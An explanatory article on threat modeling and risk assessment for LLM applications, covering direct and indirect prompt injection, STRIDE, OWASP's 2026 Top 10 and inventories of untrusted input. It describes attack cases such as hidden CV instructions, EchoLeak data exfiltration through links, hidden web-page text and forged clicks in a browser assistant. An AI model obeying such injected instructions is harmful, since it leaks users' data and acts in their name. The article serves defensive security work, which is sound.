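# Threat modeling and risk assessment for applications built on large language models

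## How LLM applications are attacked and what a threat model adds

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. Companies have built LLMs into customer-service chats, search engines, email clients and programming tools. An LLM application is software that shows an LLM's output to people, passes it to other programs or uses it to trigger actions. Like other software, these applications attract attackers because they hold private data and can take actions such as sending messages or changing records.

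Threat modeling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Risk assessment adds an estimate of how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do. Both practices are older than language models, and most of their vocabulary still applies. But all LLM applications share a basic weakness, so finding it in a particular application is very weak evidence of how much danger that application is in.

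### One request through an application

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to check whether a supplier has confirmed Thursday's delivery and, if so, add it to the calendar. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives for one response, whatever their source. The context opens with the system prompt, in which the operator (the company that runs the application) describes the assistant's task, its rules and the functions it may call. The employee's request follows. The application then searches the employee's mailbox and appends the messages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. The supplier wrote one of these messages, so it is untrusted input, meaning content in the context that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered.

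The model processes the whole sequence and produces text, which may be an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request that names a function (here, the one that creates calendar entries) and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software parses the tool call and carries it out, using whatever credentials the operator has given it. The model itself has no connection to the calendar. The tool result, such as a confirmation or an error message, goes back into the context, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Eventually it produces the final output, which the application displays.

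A model-triggered action is an operation that software carries out because of the model's output. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of these actions, using the result of each to decide the next. Some of the functions available to the model may come from a plugin, a third-party component that gives the model data or functions. In that case, another company's text also enters the context.

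*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the security consultant GTKlondike, divides a simple LLM application into four elements: external sources of text, the model, server-side functions and private data. Three trust boundaries separate the model from the other elements. These are points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that different parties control or that deserve different degrees of trust. GTKlondike treats the boundary between the model and the outside world as running in both directions, because anyone who can influence the model's input can also influence its output. Code that receives the output should therefore treat it as untrusted. The model has no internal concept of which users may see which data, so permission checks have to be in the functions and the data stores.

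In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) draw a wider system boundary that includes stored memory, monitoring and the human operators. Memory belongs in the diagram because text that an application saves in one session can return to the context in a later one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The nearest precedent in conventional software is SQL injection. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A web shop might look up a customer by pasting the name from a form into an SQL command. If a visitor enters SQL syntax where a name should be, the database interprets part of the input as a command and executes it. Parameterized queries fix this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the name separately, as a value. The database never interprets the value as part of the command, whatever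 characters it contains.

A language model has no placeholder of this kind. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model calculates a probability for each possible next token given everything so far:

p(next token | all preceding tokens)

The system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's email are all in one sequence on the right-hand side of that bar. Developers can label each part and train a model to favor the operator's instructions over anything in an email, but the labels are also tokens and the preference is a learned tendency. Lecture slides from UT Austin place a trust boundary inside the context, where trusted instructions meet untrusted data. That is a reasonable place for the boundary, but nothing in the model enforces it.

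In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally clean fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks that with an LLM they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use of an LLM. He puts the potential impact at the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. Excessive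 agency, meaning more functions or permissions than the task needs, therefore increases the potential damage from every successful attack.

David C bases this argument on how current models work and says only that there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will appear. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own products. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models would often obey plain instructions that someone had edited into a Wikipedia article, and later models do so less. Attackers responded by writing messages that resemble ordinary business correspondence. An assessor therefore has to allow for a persistent weakness and for a success rate that changes with the model and the attacker.

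### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is content that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the content, for instance to get around the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the content is in material that the application reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the system hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

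Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an attacker can plant instructions in material an application is likely to retrieve, and so affect other people's sessions remotely. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case, invisible text on a web page affected the model when the browser's chat sidebar read the page.

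Their list of possible harms includes data theft, fraud, false summaries, denial of service and "worms", in which an email assistant forwards the malicious text to new victims. The demonstrations were qualitative. They showed that such attacks were possible against systems of that time, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed today.

Sources define prompt injection somewhat differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases where a third party misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may obtain forbidden text, whereas an outsider who injects instructions into a connected assistant may obtain the user's files.

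Some attacks don't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks in which a user copies text from a web page and pastes it into the chat, unaware that it contains instructions. The injection is direct because the user supplied the text, but the user is also the victim. It is safer to base a threat model on who could have written the text than on who entered it.

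### From a weakness to a risk

Security staff often use "vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" interchangeably in conversation, but an assessment has to distinguish them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies most of the standard definitions, and its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs.

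The meaning of "exposure" is less settled. NIST's *Exposure* glossary entry has two definitions, one of which, the combination of likelihood and impact, is hard to distinguish from risk itself. For LLM applications, it is more useful to define exposure narrowly as the extent to which an attacker can get content or requests to the weakness in a particular deployment.

The table applies the terms to one model in two deployments. In the first, employees type questions into a chat window and the model answers using only the system prompt and the question. In the second, the application also reads each employee's mailbox and can send messages from it.

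| Term | Meaning | Chat window only | With mailbox access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone or something could exploit | The model may follow instructions in any text it receives | The same |
| Threat | An event that could cause harm | Pasted text makes the model give a false answer | An outsider's email makes the assistant forward private messages |
| Exposure | How far an attacker can reach the weakness | Employees, and authors of text that employees paste in | Anyone who can email an employee |
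| Likelihood | The chance, over a stated period, that the event occurs and does harm | Low, if employees rarely paste outside text | Higher, since sending an email costs almost nothing |
| Impact | The size of the harm | A wrong answer on one screen | Loss of correspondence, messages in the employee's name |
| Risk | Likelihood and impact taken together | Low | Possibly high |

The vulnerability is the same in both deployments, and a test of the model alone would give both the same result. The mailbox changes nearly everything else, because it lets strangers put text in the model's context and also puts private material there for them to steal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly point out that text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

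The mailbox assistant may still leak data even if it can't send messages, as happened with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, places it in a family of attacks in which malicious instructions lead the assistant to read private data and put it into a web address that points to the attacker's server, so that the data leaves through the assistant's displayed answer. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, Microsoft fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The case is good evidence that this path existed in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers use such paths.

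NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack and the chance that the attempt results in harm. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing. That figure concerns only the second chance, and only for one particular user request, which asked the assistant to research the day's emails in depth. Testing the model cannot determine how many people would send such an email to a given company.

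### Four questions and six kinds of threat

The most common framework for organizing this work comes from Adam Shostack, a security engineer who developed it between 2006 and 2014, partly during his time at Microsoft. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the wording:

1. *What are we working on?* The answer is usually a diagram. For the office assistant it would show the mailbox, the model, the calendar function and the boundaries between them.
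2. *What can go wrong?* Shostack keeps the question informal so that people without security training can answer it.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. "Fix" would be too narrow a word.
4. *Did we do a good job?* The question covers both whether the analysis found real problems and whether it was worth the effort.

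Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team's attention on the part it is changing now, while changes are still easy to make. He accepts that a narrow view can miss threats that arise only when parts combine, but warns that the wider the view becomes, the less it produces that a team can act on. Accepting that limitation seems sensible for most software, but less so for LLM applications, where one team may connect the mailbox and another may add the sending function, and the serious threat exists only when both are in place.

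STRIDE helps answer the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it at Microsoft in *The threats to our products* as a list of six categories for engineers to check during design. GTKlondike pairs each category with the security property it violates.

| Category | Meaning | Property at stake | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | An email poses as an instruction from the operator |
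| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | Integrity | Text in an email causes a false calendar entry |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a trace that leads back to the person responsible | Non-repudiation | The log records the assistant's action but not the email behind it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | A reply to an outsider contains private messages |
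| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Availability | An email sets off repeated searches that use up the quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | Authorization | An outsider with no account gets messages sent from an employee's address |

Attackers can use prompt injection to bring about all six threats, so it does not belong to any single row. The closest examples in the 1999 article are under elevation of privilege, where Kohnfelder and Garg mention untrusted data that runs as code inside a trusted process, and servers that perform privileged operations for unauthorized users.

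STRIDE does not cover every failure of an LLM application. A misleading summary of a genuine email changes no stored data, so it fits "tampering" only loosely, and a wrong answer with no attacker behind it does not fit STRIDE at all. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add objectives for LLM systems, including safety, fairness and "agency control", which means keeping the model within the user's intent and the organization's policy.

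STRIDE also doesn't rank threats, and a team that applies its six categories to every boundary will soon have more entries than it can handle. A simple rule for choosing among them is that a weakness matters when an attacker can reach it and it leads to a harm someone cares about. OpenAI uses a similar rule for ChatGPT, in which an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). NIST makes the same point about older software, noting that SQL injection is not a threat to an organization with no database system.

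The rule could fail because it depends on the assessor knowing what an attacker can reach. NIST counts undiscovered vulnerabilities and unrecognized dependencies among the ordinary sources of uncertainty in risk assessment, and notes that some weaknesses become open to attack only after an attacker has exploited others. If this happens often in LLM applications, a team that follows the rule will set aside some of the weaknesses it most needed to fix.

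## Describing the deployment and selecting the risks that apply

To judge what an attacker can reach, an assessor needs to know all the parts of the application, and often no single person in the company does. One team might run the mailbox, another might pay for the model, and someone in a third may have recently added a plugin. The assessor therefore starts by making an inventory and a diagram of the application, then uses them to narrow a long catalog of possible threats to the ones that apply.

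### The deployment inventory

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, has a reference on AI security called the AI Exchange. According to its opening page, *AI Security Overview*, a team can start by tracing how data, instructions and actions move through the system. The team then records the components involved at each step and names an owner or supplier for each component.

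The table shows what an inventory might contain for the office assistant, at an imaginary company of 400 people.

| What to record | Example entry | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | All employees, after signing in | Who can type to the model |
| Assets | Mail, calendars, internal documents, the right to send in an employee's name, the model budget | What an attack could damage |
| Likely attackers and motives | A fraudster who wants a payment redirected; a competitor who wants price lists; a disgruntled employee | Which threats someone would bother to carry out |
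| Model hosting | A supplier runs the model and keeps logs for 30 days | Who can see the context, and who must protect the model |
| Data sources | The employee's mailbox; an index of company documents | Whose text the model reads |
| Plugins | A package-tracking service that another company runs | Which outsiders supply data or functions |
| Actions | Search mail, create calendar entries, send mail | What a manipulated model could do |
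| Output destinations | A chat panel that displays links and images; calendars; recipients' inboxes; logs | Where data could go, and which programs interpret it |

The hosting entry usually needs more detail than this. One product may use a supplier's large model to write answers and a small model on the company's own servers to sort search results, so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component separately. A supplier's "private instance" may be a private access point to a model that runs on shared machines. A model has to process its input unencrypted, so with a hosted model the company's email leaves the company in readable form, though OWASP adds that the supplier may protect that text better than the company could. Retention periods can also change, as when a US court made OpenAI keep logs for a lawsuit.

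Document indexes need similar care. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application answers from documents it retrieves. The search often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, which the application keeps in a vector store. According to OWASP, vector stores rarely enforce the original documents' permissions. An employee with no access to the personnel folder might then get an answer based on it, even without an attack. The inventory should state whose permissions the search applies, whether deleting a document also deletes its passages from the index, and what the application does when a permission check fails. If the application continues with unfiltered results, an attacker can bypass the check by making it fail.

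To fill in the motives entry, a team can follow OWASP's suggestion and consider what an attacker would gain from misleading this particular model. People tend instead to list whatever attackers they have read about. A spammer gains from fooling a spam filter, but a patient who photographs a rash for diagnosis normally gains nothing from a wrong result. OWASP gives the exception of a patient who paints on a rash to get compensation from a restaurant. Motives are the least certain part of the inventory, so a team should be more reluctant to dismiss a threat for lack of motive than for lack of access.

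The inventory also needs a date and version numbers. A change to the model, a prompt, a tool or a retrieval source can invalidate earlier test results, even if nobody considered it a security change.

### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows the same facts using boxes and arrows. The boxes represent people, programs and data stores, the label on each arrow names what passes along it, and dashed lines mark the trust boundaries.

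The diagram for the office assistant has the employee and the outside senders at one edge and the application in the middle. The application reads from the mailbox and the document index, and exchanges text with the supplier's model and the package-tracking plugin. The functions that create calendar entries and send mail are at the other edge, along with the panel that displays answers. Dashed lines cross the arrows between the outside senders and the mailbox, between the application and each of the two outside companies, and between the model's output and everything that uses it.

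The assumptions behind a diagram should be written beside it. GTKlondike's threat model is an early example. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, published it in the week that OWASP began its list of LLM risks. GTKlondike assumed a private or fine-tuned model, so his diagram has no boundary between the application and a model supplier. The office assistant's diagram needs one. He also assumed that the application stored conversations and checked who could use the model, but had no checks between the model and internal components. He excluded ordinary web flaws and denial of service.

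### Applying STRIDE to each element

GTKlondike goes through the diagram one trust boundary at a time. For each boundary, he would normally draw up three tables, one for the element on each side and one for the channel between them, but he uses only two in his high-level example. Each table has a row for each STRIDE category and columns for strengths and weaknesses.

He finds seven vulnerabilities this way. Four are at the boundary between the outside world and the model:

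- Users can override the system prompt's restrictions.
- Users can change settings such as the response length or the choice of model.
- Users may submit private information to a third party.
- The model cannot reliably withhold anything in its context.

At the boundary between the model and server-side functions, text that an outsider influenced can reach the functions unfiltered, and the functions' results can return to the model unfiltered. Unfiltered output is also a risk at the boundary between the model and private data, where the model's lack of any concept of authorization is a further risk.

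The next table applies the method to one element of the office assistant, the function that sends mail.

| STRIDE category | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The function accepts calls only from the application | It cannot distinguish a call that the employee wanted from one that an email prompted |
| Tampering | Nobody can edit a message after it leaves | The model supplies the recipient and the text, so injected instructions can change both |
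| Repudiation | The log records every call | The log omits the content that was in the context at the time |
| Information disclosure | The function sends only from the signed-in employee's account | Any address can receive anything the model has read |
| Denial of service | The mail server limits messages per hour | A repeating agent could use up the employee's allowance |
| Elevation of privilege | The function cannot open other mailboxes | An outsider gains the use of the employee's right to send |

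The strengths column records why the team thought a threat was absent. If an administrator later removes the hourly limit, a reviewer can see which conclusion depended on it.

Going element by element is thorough, but the results depend on the assumptions. GTKlondike left out denial of service and treated made-up answers as a known limitation of LLMs. He also doubted that training data poisoning happened often enough outside academic work to belong on the list. These choices were reasonable for an early example, but denial of service and made-up answers, listed by OWASP as "unbounded consumption" and "misinformation", rose in its 2026 ranking.

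*Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP's guide to threats against agents, says that methods such as STRIDE were developed around traditional software vulnerabilities, so teams must extend them or map them to AI vulnerabilities. It recommends looking at MAESTRO, which extends STRIDE with architectural layers for agents. OWASP did not use MAESTRO for the guide, partly because formal methods can put off newcomers. For a first assessment, a STRIDE table for each element plus a separate catalog of AI threats is probably enough.

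### The AI Exchange decision tree

The AI Exchange has a catalog of this kind and a decision tree to narrow it down. The assessor answers questions about the system, and each answer adds or excludes threats. For each threat that applies in theory, the assessor then considers whether its impact would matter in this use case. For example, model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, so there is no need to defend against it if that data is not sensitive. OWASP's contributors report seeing many protections against threats that made no practical difference.

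Three branches cover most of what matters for the office assistant.

In the branch on untrusted text, the assessor first checks whether the model is generative, as every LLM is. Direct prompt injection applies if an attacker can provide input and the output could lead to harm. Indirect prompt injection applies if the system inserts untrusted data into the prompt, which the assistant does whenever it retrieves an outsider's email. The assessor then checks whether the model can trigger actions, which adds no new threat but raises the impact of those already listed. Finally, the assessor checks whether the manipulated model could reach sensitive data and send it where an attacker can see it. The assistant can do both, so the assessor adds theft of mail to the list.

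OWASP uses this branch to show how a threat can be ruled out. If a company worries only about data leaks and its system has no way to send data to an attacker, such as email, then indirect prompt injection "remains theoretical" and needs no treatment. The logic is sound, but an assessor who looks only for a send function will miss the chat panel, which could leak data through the links and images it displays, much as in EchoLeak. OWASP describes this channel in a note further down the branch. Checking the output destinations in the inventory would be safer than relying on the list of actions.

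The threats to a model depend on who trains and runs it. If a supplier trains the model, the main threat is that someone tampered with it before the company received it. If the company trains or fine-tunes the model itself, it has to consider poisoned training data, direct changes to the model during development, leaks of sensitive training data and, if the model is valuable, theft. A company that runs its own model must also protect it from tampering while it is in use.

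The office assistant uses a supplier's model without changes, so the main tasks in this branch are choosing the supplier carefully and checking what it does with input. But if the company fine-tunes the model on old correspondence to make its replies sound more natural, years of private mail become training data. Several threats that the team had ruled out would then apply, even though employees would see only a change in tone.

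An attacker may try to manipulate the retrieved documents, stored memory or system prompt that a system adds to the input, and may also steal this material if the application keeps it in a database. For retrieval systems, OWASP also asks who can add or edit documents, whether the search enforces the original permissions, and whether anything besides the normal import process can write to the index. The assistant searches only the user's own mailbox, so that search raises no permission problem. The document index may raise one, and any employee who can save a file to an indexed folder can influence other employees' answers.

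Two threats need little investigation. Any model that produces text could produce code that a browser or another program then executes, and every application needs some protection against overuse.

The tree covers only threats to AI-specific assets, so it supplements an ordinary security review. It addresses manipulation by attackers but not answers that are wrong for other reasons. A team that relied on it alone could fail to consider what happens if the assistant confidently gives the wrong delivery date.

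### OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risk categories, on August 3, 2026. Security teams, auditors and buyers often treat the list as a baseline. The AI Exchange describes it as a quick way to raise awareness and says it is intentionally incomplete.

Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for LLM applications, suggests naming the feature that makes each category reachable. If a category has no such feature, either it is out of scope or the assessor has overlooked something. For each entry, the table gives one deployment fact that makes the risk relevant and one that removes or reduces it.

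| 2026 rank | Entry (2025 rank) | Relevant if | Irrelevant or much reduced if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Someone outside the operator's control can influence what the model reads | Nobody outside can influence it, or no output could cause harm |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Confidential data enters the context, logs or training data | The application holds only public information and users enter nothing private |
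| 3 | Excessive agency (6) | Software acts on the model's output | People only read the output |
| 4 | Supply chain (3) | Other organizations supply the model, data or plugins | Rarely irrelevant; with a hosted model and no plugins, it is mostly a matter of checking one supplier |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (4) | The operator trains a model, or outsiders can alter documents that the application retrieves | A supplier trains the model and the application retrieves nothing, which leaves the supplier's own precautions |
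| 6 | Unbounded consumption (10) | Strangers or a looping agent can run up costs for the operator | A few known users share a hard spending limit |
| 7 | Misinformation (9) | A person or program acts on answers without checking them | Someone checks each answer against a reliable source first |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (7, as "system prompt leakage") | The hidden parts of the context contain passwords, access rules or other details that help an attacker | The operator could publish the whole context without harm |
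| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | Similarity search selects what the model reads | The application has no vector store or similar component |
| 10 | Improper output handling (5) | A browser, terminal, database or other program interprets the output | The application displays the output as plain text |

All ten entries are relevant to the office assistant, so for that application the list serves only as a reminder. Fewer apply to a simpler application, such as a museum's website chatbot that gives every visitor plain-text answers from a few published pages in its system prompt. The chatbot has no private data, actions or vector store, so an assessor can rule out four or five entries almost immediately.

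Plugins no longer have their own entry in the OWASP list. The 2023 edition had one for insecure plugin design, but OWASP later split the subject between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. Entry numbers also change between editions, so a finding should always state the edition. For example, "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

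### The agentic list and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list applies when the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause downstream effects. Many real incidents straddle the two lists, and OWASP recommends reading both.

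OWASP's guide to agent threats describes some of the risks that agents add. An attacker who writes to an agent's memory can influence later sessions. Agents often work through machine accounts, which may get less oversight than an employee's login. OWASP also warns that an agent can chain tools in ways that get around their individual restrictions, for instance by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and placing it in a response that someone else can see. A reviewer who approves each tool separately could miss that combination.

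MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. Tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out, and techniques are ways of achieving them. OWASP's lists help a team notice a kind of risk, while ATLAS is more useful for writing out the steps an attacker would take to cause it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an appendix to the new LLM list maps all ten entries to nine frameworks, including ATLAS. An assessor can therefore look up the techniques for a relevant entry, but still has to check that each one is possible in the deployment.

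### What the 2026 ranking measures

Earlier editions of the LLM list ranked risks by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them into categories. The vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in a statement from OWASP (2026) that the change tested the community's expertise against real incidents.

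Prompt injection came first in the vote and stayed first in OWASP's overall ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, by OWASP's own account, it would miss the top ten if raw incident counts alone decided the ranking.

The weights alone do not fully explain how. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two ranks:

score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

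An entry that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would score 2 and finish ahead, since lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, finished second overall, but a weighted average of ranks would probably have put it first. Presumably OWASP combined scores rather than ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a low incident count, or the leaders applied some judgment at the end.

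OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that the low count understates the risk because teams fight prompt injection hard and "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, since a low number of bank burglaries wouldn't show that banks can do without vaults. But Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts mean "the defenses are working". Showing that would take figures on blocked attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended applications. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure is prominent in the incident record. If defense explains the difference, it must reduce reports of prompt injection much more than reports of leaks.

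How incidents are sorted could produce the same pattern, because prompt injection is usually a cause and several other entries describe results. An analyst could reasonably file EchoLeak under prompt injection (the cause), sensitive information disclosure (the result) or improper output handling (the way the data got out). If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single category and tended to choose the visible harm, many successful injections would count toward other entries.

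Injections may also be under-reported. A victim may notice that data leaked without learning that an email caused it, particularly if the application did not log the model's context. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many organizations use, so a successful attack on one company's internal assistant may never appear in them. The 1,075 incidents without enough detail to classify might also include a disproportionate number of injections, since identifying one requires knowing what the model had read.

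Another explanation is that attackers may still use prompt injection fairly rarely, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary fraud work well enough. The low count would then be roughly accurate for the period, but a poor guide to what happens once more assistants can move money or change records. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations, several of which are probably partly true.

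Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Invicti thinks teams underestimate it because they still picture a wrong answer in a chat window, when the answer may now trigger an action in another system. That may be right, but reporting could account for some of the gap here too. Anyone can recognize a false answer once it has caused embarrassment, and it can be recorded in a database of AI harms without anyone having to find an attacker. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

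### Using a general ranking locally

Even a perfect count of incidents across all applications would not give the right order of risks for a particular application. To turn a count into a rate, such as how often misinformation harms a given type of application, an assessor would also need to know how many such applications exist and how heavily people use them. OWASP's totals include neither figure. The totals also combine applications with very different features. Excessive agency ranks third but is irrelevant to the museum's chatbot, whose main problems are more likely to be the computing bill (sixth) and wrong opening hours (seventh).

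A low rank can also be misleading. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope. Patel attributes such falls to other entries becoming more urgent, not to a decline in the risks themselves. In a tool that turns employees' questions into database commands and runs them with full permissions, improper output handling could easily be the most serious problem.

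Practitioners also disagree about the ranking for reasons that depend on the deployment. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to ranking excessive agency so high because, he argues, an AI system needs freedom to act to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument has some merit for a well-supervised agent that maintains software, but it doesn't justify letting an office assistant send email to any address.

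A team should set its priorities from its own inventory and diagram, and estimate the likelihood and impact of each attack path before assigning scores. The general ranking is a useful check afterwards. If the team ranks prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure near the bottom of its list, it should be able to point to the fact in its inventory that justifies this.

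## Finding every source of untrusted input

The deployment inventory has only one row for data sources, so the assessor needs a second inventory of everything the model reads. Teams often count only the chat box, perhaps because it is the only input they see when they use the application. For the office assistant, the chat box is also the hardest input for outsiders to reach. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attacker who influences the data or tools a model uses may not need any input from the user.

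### Four questions about each source

A good way to make the list is to record the complete context for a few dozen real requests and trace where each part came from. Design documents tend to leave out small things such as file names, calendar titles and error messages, and an outsider may have written any of these. For each source, the assessor then asks:

1. Who can write to it?
2. What would it cost an outsider to write to it?
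3. Does the user see the text that the model receives?
4. How long does the text persist?

A source often contains text from people other than its owner, so a familiar domain name identifies who runs a page but not necessarily who wrote the text on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 pieces of text written to instruct AI systems. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of them, outside contributors, such as companies posting job advertisements, for 17.6%, and commenters for 1.8%.

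The effort an attack requires affects how many people will try it. Anyone can email every employee at once, but if the assistant finds pages through web search, an attacker also has to get a page into the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, which the security company Zscaler documented, in which attackers manipulated search rankings to do this. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

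Models often receive text that users can't see. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Others were in tiny text or text that matched the background color. An application may then erase the difference between hidden and visible text. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a test by the security company Forcepoint in which a browsing tool downloaded a whole page, extracted all the text and gave it to the model without any markup. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages with hidden instructions, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time if they received plain text, compared with a rate of 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was kept. The assessor should therefore read the extracted text and not just look at the page in a browser.

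An attack has more chances to work if its instructions persist. An instruction in a chat message usually disappears with the conversation, but an email can sit in a mailbox for years until a search retrieves it. By then, it may be hard to trace the harm to the email. A web page's author can also change the text after someone has reviewed it.

### The input inventory

The table answers the four questions for ten common sources. The office assistant has only some of them, but companies tend to add more over time.

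| Source | Who can write to it | Cost to an outsider | Does the user see it? | How long it persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text | The user; the author of anything the user pastes; software that can submit requests | Getting a user to paste something | Yes, though few people read a long paste closely | Usually one conversation |
| Email | Anyone who knows or guesses an address | Almost nothing | Often not, since the application can retrieve unopened mail | Until someone deletes it |
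| Web pages | The site's operator, contributors and commenters | Low, but higher if the page must rank well in a search | Rarely in full | As long as the page is online, with changes at any time |
| Shared files | Everyone with editing rights; the original author | An attachment or a sharing invitation | Partly; comments and hidden cells are easy to miss | Until someone deletes every copy |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can save to an indexed folder; authors of imported material | An employee's account, or an employee who saves an outside file | Usually only the resulting answer | Until the index drops the passage |
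| Code repositories | Developers, authors of outside packages, anyone who can file a bug report | A free account, if the project is public | Only the parts the developer opens | Often indefinitely, in old versions and copies |
| Images | Whoever made or edited the image | As for the email, page or file that carries it | Yes, except for faint or very small text | As long as the carrier |
| Tool results | The tool's supplier, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Sometimes as little as filling in a form | Rarely | One session, or longer in a cache |
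| Stored memory | Anyone whose text was in the context when the application saved the memory | As for the original source | Only if the user checks the saved entries | Months or years |
| Other agents' messages | The other agent's operator, and anyone who can write to its inputs | As for the cheapest of those inputs | Rarely | As long as either agent keeps them |

Even input in the row for user text can come from an outsider. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar.

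Tool results can contain text from the tool's provider and from the people who supply its data, and the second group is easy to forget. The company can investigate the firm behind the package-tracking plugin, and a malicious plugin is a separate problem. But if senders can add a delivery note to a parcel, even a plugin that works as intended will pass on whatever they wrote.

### Why internal sources can be untrusted

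Whether to trust internal content depends on who could have written it, not where the company keeps it. A company mailbox is behind a login but consists largely of text from strangers. A customer database may contain notes that customers typed into a web form. ITPro reports that Forcepoint's list of places where an attacker could hide instructions includes support tickets, email footers, workplace chat messages and knowledge-base articles.

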